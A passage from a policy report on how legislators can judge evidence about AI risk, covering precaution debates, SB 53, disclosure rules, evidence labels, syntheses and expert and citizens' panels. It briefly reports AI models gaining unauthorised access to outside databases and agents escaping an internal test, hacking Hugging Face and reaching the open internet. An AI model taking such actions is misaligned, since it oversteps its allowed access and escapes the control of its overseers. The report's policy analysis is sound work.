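or 69 percent. The clean record was therefore almost no evidence that the shuttle was safe.

### Testing the positions

The false alarms Casado cites show that some warnings were wrong, but not that precaution was a mistake. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 in February 2019 and released it nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. But a company can reverse its own decision more easily than a legislature can repeal a law, so this case supports caution only when it is easy to undo.

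His claim that the discussion rested on hypotheticals is also out of date. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that AI models have since exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. This is good evidence that AI increases the risk from hacking, but it does not show how much AI adds to other risks, such as that of a biological attack.

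A more basic difficulty is that AI companies hold much of the evidence on marginal risk. If legislators cannot require disclosure until they understand the risk, and cannot understand the risk without disclosure, they may never meet Casado's condition. In a later podcast from his firm, a16z, he recommended regulating how people use AI. This works well for fraud or fake images, but it would do little about the agents that escaped OpenAI's internal test in July 2026, because no customer was using them.

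The position of Casper and colleagues has the opposite weakness. They are right that an absence of recorded harm proves little, but many imaginable harms have left no record, and most of them will never happen. Legislators who accept weak claims will also pass costly rules against some harms that never happen. Such rules are hard to repeal, because officials have jobs enforcing them and companies that have paid to comply may be glad that new rivals must pay too.

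Both sides should also apply their standard consistently. Transformer, a news outlet covering AI policy, observed that many people calling for evidence-based policy were critics of SB 1047 who doubted that AI could be catastrophic. When one of these critics testifies, a legislator can ask whether they demand equally strong evidence for the claim that a law will drive companies away.

### Whether the tobacco comparison holds

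Casper and colleagues warn that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They ask readers to guess the subject of three quotations: one from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but careful scientists also ask for more observation when a question is open, so readers can't tell from the wording whether the doubt is honest or manufactured.

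*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. Tobacco companies confirmed the link in their own research but still paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packets.

Nobody has shown that AI developers have proof of catastrophic danger and deny it, as tobacco companies did with the harms of smoking. Some developers have published findings against their own interest. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic added safeguards to a new Claude model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The Californian experts themselves cautioned that AI companies' motives may differ from those of tobacco companies, and several people who commented on their draft found AI companies more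 cooperative.

The comparison does hold in a narrower respect. AI companies know more about their products than regulators do, they profit if regulators find little to worry about, and outsiders often cannot check what they publish. Their openness is also mostly voluntary, and they could end it. In a 2024 transparency index, major developers scored an average of 31 percent for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15 percent for disclosing how people use their models.

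The fossil fuel case is closer to the dispute about future AI, because energy companies had forecasts of damage, whereas tobacco researchers could count deaths. In both cases, however, the warnings proved right. To learn how far to trust early warnings, a legislator would also need a list of the ones that proved wrong.

Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 statement had industry ties that it did not disclose. One was a vice-president at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies that AI rules might affect. The statement should have disclosed these ties, but they do not show that it was a delaying tactic, since two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, later helped produce the Californian report, which favoured new disclosure by the industry.

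### When acting early pays

A legislator can have good reason to act on evidence that would not satisfy a scientist. Suppose that a rule costs 10, in whatever unit suits the problem, and would prevent a loss of 100 if a suspected danger is real. If *p* is the chance that it is real, acting pays when

100 × *p* > 10

so the rule is worth having once the chance exceeds 10 percent. A scientist would not announce a discovery with an 11 percent chance of being true, because other researchers would build on it. The legislator faces different costs. Passing the rule needlessly wastes 10, while wrongly rejecting it loses 100.

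Climate policy is a real case with similar proportions. The Stern Review, which the UK government commissioned, put the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions at about 1 percent of the world's output a year and the cost of inaction at 5 to 20 percent. If action would prevent all of those losses, and they would occur only if the warnings were right, then acting would be worth the cost when the warnings had more than a 20 percent chance of being right for the smaller loss, or more than a 5 percent chance for the larger. This simplifies the problem, because the review had already allowed for uncertainty, and economists disputed how heavily it counted losses in the distant future.

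The result depends on numbers that interested parties can influence. If the rule would prevent the loss only half the time, the threshold rises to 20 percent. If it would also delay useful products worth 15, such as the safer cars and better medical diagnoses that Casado credits to AI, the total cost is 25 and the threshold rises to 50 percent. Someone who estimates the loss at 10,000 needs only a 0.1 percent chance to justify the original rule. An advocate could defend almost any rule by describing a large enough disaster, so legislators should ask what evidence supports the estimated probability and whether the rule would reduce it.

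Waiting for a study is sometimes the best choice. Suppose that the danger has a 20 percent chance of being real, and that a study costing 1 would settle the question. If no loss can happen before the study is finished, the expected cost of waiting is the study plus a one-in-five chance of needing the rule:

1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3

Passing the rule at once costs 10. But if a real danger has an even chance of causing its loss before the study is finished, waiting costs

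1 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10) = 12

and acting at once is better. The two choices are equally good when that chance is about 39 percent.

A reversible rule changes the answer again. Suppose that legislators can pass a provisional version that costs 2 while the study runs, and another 8 only if the danger proves real. The expected cost is then

1 + 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.6

however soon the danger might strike.

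| Choice | Expected cost if no loss can happen during the study | Expected cost if a real danger has an even chance of striking first |
|---|---|---|
| No rule and no study | 20 | 20 |
| Permanent rule now | 10 | 10 |
| Study first, then decide | 3 | 12 |
| Provisional rule during the study | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The provisional rule beats waiting once the chance of the danger striking first exceeds about 9 percent, but only if the rule really is reversible. If companies had to spend 7 of the 10 at the start, for example on procedures they could not resell, the provisional rule would cost 8.6 instead of 4.6. The calculation also assumes that a study can settle the question. For a rare catastrophe it may not, and legislators who wait for a conclusive answer could wait indefinitely.

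### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to pass a process rule. Like the study in the example above, a process rule gives legislators information at a fraction of the cost of the full rule.

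They list 15 such goals, none of which depends on which AI risk turns out to matter most. By their count, in February 2025 the EU fully met nine and partly met five, while the UK, Canada and the United States had each met only one, by setting up a government AI institute. The table shows their ratings for the EU, along with ratings on the same list for the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the frontier AI law known as SB 53.

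| Goal | EU, February 2025 | California, under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Government AI institute | Yes | No |
| Register of advanced models | Yes | No |
| Basic information about each model | Yes | Partly: intended uses but not scale |
| Developers' own risk assessments | Yes | Yes, in summary |
| Independent risk assessments | Partly | No, but developers must disclose how far outsiders took part |
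| Plans to reduce risks | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring reports after release | Yes | No |
| Description of security measures | Yes | Yes |
| Computing power used | Partly | No |
| Shutdown procedures | Partly | No |
| Documents open to the public and regulators | Partly | Partly, with redactions |
| Courts may compare developers' documents | No | No |
| Labels on AI-made content | Partly | Under a separate state law |
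| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Partly |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes, narrowly defined |

The EU's lead has shrunk since then because the Digital Omnibus postponed some of the AI Act's duties. The UK still has no frontier AI law. In the US, most of the new duties come from the states. New York and Illinois have joined California in passing laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

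One objection to the 15 goals is that they would burden companies. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to meet the most demanding ones. That is a good answer for those developers but not for small ones, which is why SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules later. They answer that evidence is meant to persuade legislators, and that stricter rules would follow only if it did.

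A harder problem is that companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help someone sue the firm. A duty to document risks stops companies from staying silent, but staff may still write bland assessments. Courts would help expose this by comparing one developer's documents with another's, as the list suggests.

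### California's expert report and SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to prepare a report on governing generative AI. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and released the final version on 17 June. In the report, Bommasani and colleagues counted simulations, tests and historical comparisons as evidence alongside observed harms. They pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. They did not endorse any bill, but recommended principles summed up as "trust but verify", under which companies would disclose what they know and outsiders would check it.

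Senator Scott Wiener announced on 9 July that he was rewriting SB 53 to draw on the report (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. An analysis for the California Legislature described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it measures and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. The law forbids materially false statements about these risks. The developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

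The developer must also follow its own framework, which partly resembles the 17 researchers' 2024 blueprint because both tie actions to conditions. But the developer chooses the conditions, so it has a reason to set vague ones that are hard to breach. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for a large company.

SB 53 departs most from the experts' advice on protecting people who could check the companies' claims. Bommasani and colleagues suggested considering protection for contractors as well as employees, and for reports of dangers that break no law. SB 53's new protection covers reports of such dangers, but only by employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. Winshell (2025),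 in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible.

The experts also recommended legal protection, or a safe harbour, for outside researchers who test models in good faith. Many companies' terms of service allow them to ban such researchers or take legal action against them, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for this protection. SB 53 does not provide it. The law plans a public computing cluster that could help independent researchers, but only once the state funds it.

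Later measures may fill some gaps. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that one new law creates a voluntary scheme of state-approved auditors and another requires AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires developers to be audited. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent checks by mid-November. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen outside assessment. Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report and helped write theirs, has since joined Anthropic. This does not discredit either report, but legislators should know about it because SB 53 regulates Anthropic.

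### Reviews and expiry dates

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to assess new evidence every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend whether to update the three definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. This is a sensible precaution, because the law identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them, and a model trained with less could become just as dangerous.

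Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a narrow definition of a critical safety incident and widening it as reports came in. California adopted the narrow definition but did not require anyone to revisit it, even as part of the review, although the state decided that the OpenAI agents' hack of Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold.

SB 53 has no sunset clause, which would end the law on a set date unless legislators renewed it. A sunset clause makes a rule easier to reverse, because supporters have to win another vote to keep it. Such a clause suits a costly rule based on weak evidence better than a reporting requirement, which becomes more useful as records accumulate. Companies may also delay compliance if they expect a law to lapse.

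An expiry date on a law helps only if the evidence will be ready by then. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years and ordered a study of the ban's effects. When the ban expired in 2004, researchers still could not measure its effects reliably, partly because people could keep the weapons they already owned. Legislators who set an expiry date for an AI rule should therefore decide at the start what to measure, who will supply the data, and what result would justify renewal.

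## Ways to improve what reaches legislators

A legislature can ask contributors for more information or seek evidence from people who would not otherwise submit it. Most of the ideas below have been used in courts, medicine or climate policy, and a few have already been tried in AI policy.

Policymakers sometimes act on research. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues told a random selection of Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Their municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters, an increase of about a third. But reminder letters are cheap and hardly anyone objects to them, which is not true of most AI rules.

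In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed 73 trials that 30 American cities had run on their own letters and messages. The cities adopted the new version only 27 percent of the time, and strong results made them little more likely to do so. They were much more likely to change a letter they already sent than to start sending a new one. If legislative committees are similar, a reform is most likely to last when it changes something they already do, such as inviting written evidence.

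### What contributors should disclose

The easiest reform is to require a short form with every submission. Contributors would state who paid for the work, what they stand to gain or lose from the rule, and where others can find the data. The US Supreme Court already requires similar disclosures from anyone who files a brief in somebody else's case. They must say whether a lawyer for either side wrote any of the brief and who else helped pay for it.

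Disclosure can change how people judge evidence, but not always for the better. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials and varied the stated funder at random. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had paid for the trial as when the government had, and they marked down rigorous company-funded trials along with weak ones. Legislators who reacted the same way would discount too much of the evidence on AI, where a company may be the only source of good data. In a later trial at a medical journal, telling reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest did not change their ratings.

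Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make an adviser exaggerate more. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount their advice enough. A committee that collects disclosures therefore still needs someone to check the figures.

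A long disclosure form could deter small groups such as tenants' associations, which are less likely than trade associations to have a lawyer who can answer ten questions about their finances. The committee could ask individuals and small groups a single question about their interests and keep the full form for organisations that submit original figures or employ lobbyists.

Requests for data need some flexibility too. In January 2021 the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted a rule giving less weight to certain studies if outsiders could not examine the data. Scientists objected that this would count against health research based on confidential patient records, and a court struck the rule down within a month. A similarly strict rule for evidence on AI would penalise studies of private conversations with chatbots. Contributors who cannot publish their data could instead explain why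 and name someone independent who has checked it.

### Labels for kind and strength

Committees could also label the main claims in their own reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, labels many findings by how strong the evidence is and how far experts agree. It also defines certain phrases as probabilities, so "very likely" means at least 90 percent. Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested these phrases on people in 24 countries and found that readers took "very likely" to mean something much less certain. Printing the number beside the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

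Nesta first had a language model give each document a single overall score out of five. The scores were inconsistent and users could not tell how the tool had reached them, so it now explains each rating.

Jobs provide a good test of labelling. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis with contributions from more than 100 experts, found no effect of AI on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in certain occupations. In a speech, this could easily become "AI is taking young people's jobs". One of the best-known studies behind such claims is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). A committee could label it like this:

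| Item | Label |
|---|---|
| Claim | AI has reduced employment among young Americans in the occupations most exposed to it |
| Kind of evidence | Comparison of payroll records from before and after late 2022 |
| Who produced it | Stanford economists, with data from the payroll company ADP |
| Interests | One author co-founded a company that advises businesses on AI |
| Sample | Millions of workers, but only at firms that use ADP |
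| Did employment fall? | Strong evidence that it fell relative to less exposed occupations at these firms |
| Did AI cause the fall? | Limited evidence; the authors compared workers within the same firm, which rules out some other causes |
| Conflicting evidence | A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no effect on earnings or hours |
| Fair wording | "Young workers have lost ground in the most exposed occupations, and AI may be one reason" |

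The label has separate entries for whether employment fell and whether AI caused the fall, because the study is much stronger evidence for the first. The label should also include a date. In July 2026 the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) still listed labour-market effects among the subjects on which research did not support a clear conclusion.

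Grading can favour well-funded research, as its critics rightly say. A union cannot buy millions of payroll records, so its survey of 200 members will get a lower grade even if it is the first sign of a real problem. Committees can reduce this unfairness by grading each piece of evidence for the question it addresses, and by giving unstudied questions a separate label so that readers do not mistake missing research for evidence of safety. When only one side can afford to do research, a committee could also commission its own study.

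A committee could label only the ten or so claims on which its recommendations depend, since labelling every sentence would take too long. Labelling those claims might take a clerk a few days. The experiments on the IPCC's wording show that labels can improve understanding, but they did not test whether labels changed readers' decisions.

### Independent syntheses

A synthesis saves legislators from judging hundreds of studies one by one. The 96 experts whose approach to peer review Bommasani described wrote the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which came out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The report makes no policy recommendations. Thirty countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN nominated members of an advisory panel, but the experts had the final say over the content.

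The criteria for choosing sources include originality, openness about methods, and influence on other scientists. The last favours established researchers, and no criterion concerns who paid for the work. Both editions partly make up for this omission by marking many references to companies' own publications with an asterisk.

For the 2026 edition, outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The advisory panel, senior researchers, civil society groups and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI then commented on a combined draft, and the writers decided which comments to accept. Companies can catch technical errors that others miss, but they also have an interest in how a report describes their products. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments and its authors' replies. Adopting this practice would let legislators see what the companies had asked for.

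The second edition of the International AI Safety Report covers fewer risks than the first. Bengio and colleagues concentrated on risks from the most capable models and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but they added scenarios from the OECD and forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute. A committee studying hiring software would therefore find more on bias in the first edition.

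Any synthesis of AI research goes out of date quickly. The first International AI Safety Report covered evidence published before 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced results for its o3 model that were much better than those of earlier models, and the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a note telling readers to take this into account.

The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms (The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*) and do not represent their governments. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, said the members had written the preliminary report in about six weeks, according to the United Nations' transcript of the launch. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

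The UN report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Requiring broad agreement protects readers from one member's exaggeration, but it also hides warnings and doubts that only a minority shared. The panel could publish the main disagreements with the number of members on each side. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, so the report cannot cover them.

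Legislators should not treat the 2026 safety report and the UN report as independent confirmation of each other. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, two of the UN panel's members were senior advisers on the safety report, and the UN report cites the safety report. The UN report also cites Megan Garcia's Senate testimony about her son's death, so a senator who cited the report in support of that testimony could be counting the same account twice.

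It is easier to show that legislators receive these reports than that they use them. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, sent the 2025 edition to the chair of the Commons science committee on 29 January that year (Kyle, 2025), but his letter shows only that she received it. California's expert report, which SB 53 drew on, adopted the 2025 edition's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The UN panel presented its findings to governments in Geneva in July 2026, according to the research institute IISD (2026). Ressa told UN News (2026) that the question was whether the member states would act.

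In climate policy, a scientific synthesis influenced UK law quickly because a national body had the job of turning it into a specific proposal. After the IPCC reported on the effects of 1.5 degrees of warming in October 2018, the UK government asked its official adviser, the Climate Change Committee, whether to change the national target. The committee recommended net zero emissions by 2050 in May 2019, and Parliament made this law the following month. The UK has no equivalent adviser on AI.

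### Technical staff

Legislatures also need people who can tell members when a synthesis is out of date. The US Office of Technology Assessment had about 140 staff and cost about $20 million a year when it closed. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could bring it back by funding it. Supporters have tried to revive it several times. In 2018 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 195 against an amendment that would have provided $2.5 million. A $6 million proposal in 2019 also failed to become law.

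A 2019 review for Congress by the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit, favoured strengthening the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service over reviving the Office of Technology Assessment. This option was cheaper and avoided duplication, but the two agencies mainly answer requests and may not study a subject that nobody has asked about yet.

Experimental evidence suggests that this kind of support affects what members of Congress do. For *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021), Crowley and colleagues randomly assigned congressional offices to a programme that connected them with researchers on child and family policy. Staff in those offices came to value research more than staff in other offices did, and the bills their members introduced made more use of it. The study did not measure whether the bills were better,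 and its findings may not apply to AI, which changes faster than child policy.

A committee that cannot afford permanent specialists can host one as a fellow for a year. It should pay the salary itself if possible, because a fellow paid by a foundation or company brings that funder's interests into the office.

### Structured expert judgement

When research has no answer, a committee usually asks experts one after another, and a confident first speaker can influence the rest. In structured expert judgement, each expert first writes down an estimate alone. An organiser then shows the group everyone's estimates and reasons without names, and the experts discuss them. Each expert then revises their own estimate privately.

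Suppose a committee asks five experts for the chance that an AI agent will cause a serious failure at a British hospital within a year. They answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 40 percent. The mean is

(1 + 2 + 5 + 10 + 40) / 5 = 11.6

or 11.6 percent, although four of the five gave a lower figure. In the discussion it turns out that the fifth expert counted any cancelled appointment as serious, and the first counted only deaths. Once they agree on a definition, their answers are 1, 3, 5, 8 and 10 percent, with a mean of 5.4. The committee learns that much of the apparent disagreement was about the meaning of a word, and it still has a range from 1 to 10 percent to report.

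*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman and colleagues, 2011) tested the approach on questions with known answers. Experts' qualifications and reputations were poor guides to their accuracy, and their estimates improved after they compared reasons. Some organisers also give experts test questions and put more weight on the estimates of those who do well. Scientists have used this version since the 1990s to advise the authorities on the Caribbean island of Montserrat about its volcano.

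This is harder for AI because the most important questions have no close precedents to use as tests. The experts may also still disagree at the end, as the Forecasting Research Institute's participants did about the risk of extinction after months of discussion, but the committee would at least know what the experts disagreed about. An exercise like this takes several weeks of an organiser's time and perhaps two days from each expert.

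### Citizens' panels

A citizens' panel is a group of randomly selected people who hear from specialists, discuss the subject and make recommendations. It is a useful check on consultations, whose respondents volunteer. Public meetings don't solve that problem. Australia's consultation on responsible AI included roundtables and an online town hall, with 549 attendances in total, but Aaronson and Moreno could not check who attended because the government published no details about the participants.

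The closest British model is Climate Assembly UK, which six House of Commons committees commissioned in 2019. The organisers sent out 30,000 invitations, and 1,748 people (about 6 percent) agreed to take part. Because that group was self-selected, the organisers chose about 110 of them to match the population by age, sex, ethnicity, education, region and level of concern about climate change. Matching by level of concern is the most useful criterion for AI, because a panel made up mostly of worried people, or of enthusiasts, would be a weak check. The assembly cost about £520,000.

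Small panels of citizens have already met to discuss AI. In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, ran two citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester with 36 people in all. The jurors had to choose between more accurate AI systems and ones whose decisions could be explained. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes, but wanted explanations when AI was used to select job applicants or deal with offenders. In its 2020 guidance, the regulator told organisations to fit their explanations to the setting. In 2024 Belgium gathered 60 randomly selected people to discuss Europe's AI policy.

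These panels are too small for their votes to replace a poll. With 60 people, chance alone can shift a percentage by about 13 points either way. Members' reasons are more valuable than their votes, especially when people change their minds after hearing both sides. A panel on copyright and AI could have shown the UK government whether people still supported compulsory licensing after questions about its cost.

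Organisers can steer a panel through their choice of speakers, so both sides should approve the list. A panel can also have no effect if no one has agreed in advance to respond to its recommendations. Ireland's parliament had agreed to consider the recommendations of a citizens' assembly on abortion. The assembly recommended changing the law in 2017, and the next year 66 percent of voters backed removing the constitutional ban.

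### Written questions and later checks

Opposing witnesses often fail to address each other's points because legislators ask them different questions. Australian courts address this problem by having the two sides' experts give evidence together and letting them question one another. Before the trial, the judge can tell the experts to meet and write a joint statement of what they agree on and what they dispute. Courts in England have also adopted the method, and most judges and lawyers who took part in a 2016 review by the Civil Justice Council, an official advisory body, thought it helped. These were the opinions of people who already used the method, though they had also seen the older one.

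Committees could send all witnesses the same few questions two weeks before a hearing and publish the answers side by side. Before the House of Commons hearing in October 2026, MPs could have asked both Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI how long the company took to discover that its agents had reached the open internet, and which records proved it. If the answers matched, MPs could have used the hearing for other questions. A second round of written replies would also have let the former insiders, who spoke first, respond to the companies.

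Checking claims afterwards costs even less. A clerk would keep a list of predictions with dates, such as a trade association's warning that members will leave the country within two years of a law. When each date came, the committee would ask for the figures. The US Congressional Budget Office already publishes comparisons of its own past forecasts with what happened.

Some claims will remain hard to judge. If investment in AI falls after a new law, interest rates may be the reason, and if it rises, it might have risen faster without the law. The committee should therefore agree with the witness in advance on what outcome would make the claim wrong. Witnesses who expect to be called back may become more careful, or they may just make vaguer predictions, so clerks would have to insist on a number and a date.

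### What an adviser should do

Advisers who have gathered good evidence still have to decide whether to tell legislators what to do with it. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke describes four roles. The pure scientist publishes findings and leaves their use to others, the science arbiter answers factual questions, the issue advocate argues for a particular choice, and the honest broker explains the range of choices and what each would involve. Tran and colleagues, who borrowed his terms, thought universities and government bodies came closest to the science arbiter.

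Pielke's test is whether better information could settle the matter. If a tornado is approaching, everyone in the building wants to survive, and they only need to know where it is heading. A debate about abortion would go on even if everyone accepted the same facts. A science arbiter can answer whether an AI model can break a particular cipher because, as with the tornado, information would settle the question. The question of whether 16-year-olds should be allowed AI companions is closer to the abortion debate, because people disagree about how much freedom teenagers should have.

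An honest broker advising on AI companions would include at least a ban, parental consent, safety duties for operators, and no new rule among the options. The broker would explain what the evidence supports for each option, how strong that evidence is, and who would bear the burden. A bereaved parent or a company has every right to argue for one option, and the committee should hear them as advocates. An adviser on the committee's own staff should not narrow the list without saying so.

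The two international syntheses are closer to Pielke's science arbiter than to his honest broker. Bengio explained at the UN launch that making recommendations would politicise the panel's work. But recommendations are hard to avoid. The United Nations report calls a UN-based platform for dialogue on AI "one promising option", which comes close to recommending it and favours the organisation that set up the panel. Ressa handled a similar situation better when a reporter asked what would happen if governments ignored the evidence. She suggested that journalists take it to the public, but first said she was not speaking as the panel's chair.

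One person will struggle to be an honest broker on a subject they care about. Pielke thinks groups with varied views are better at it, so a committee could appoint two or three advisers who are known to disagree. The advisers might agree that a rule would protect some teenagers from harm and deprive others of a source of comfort, and even on how many are in each group. Committee members would still have to decide which effect mattered more and defend that choice to voters.
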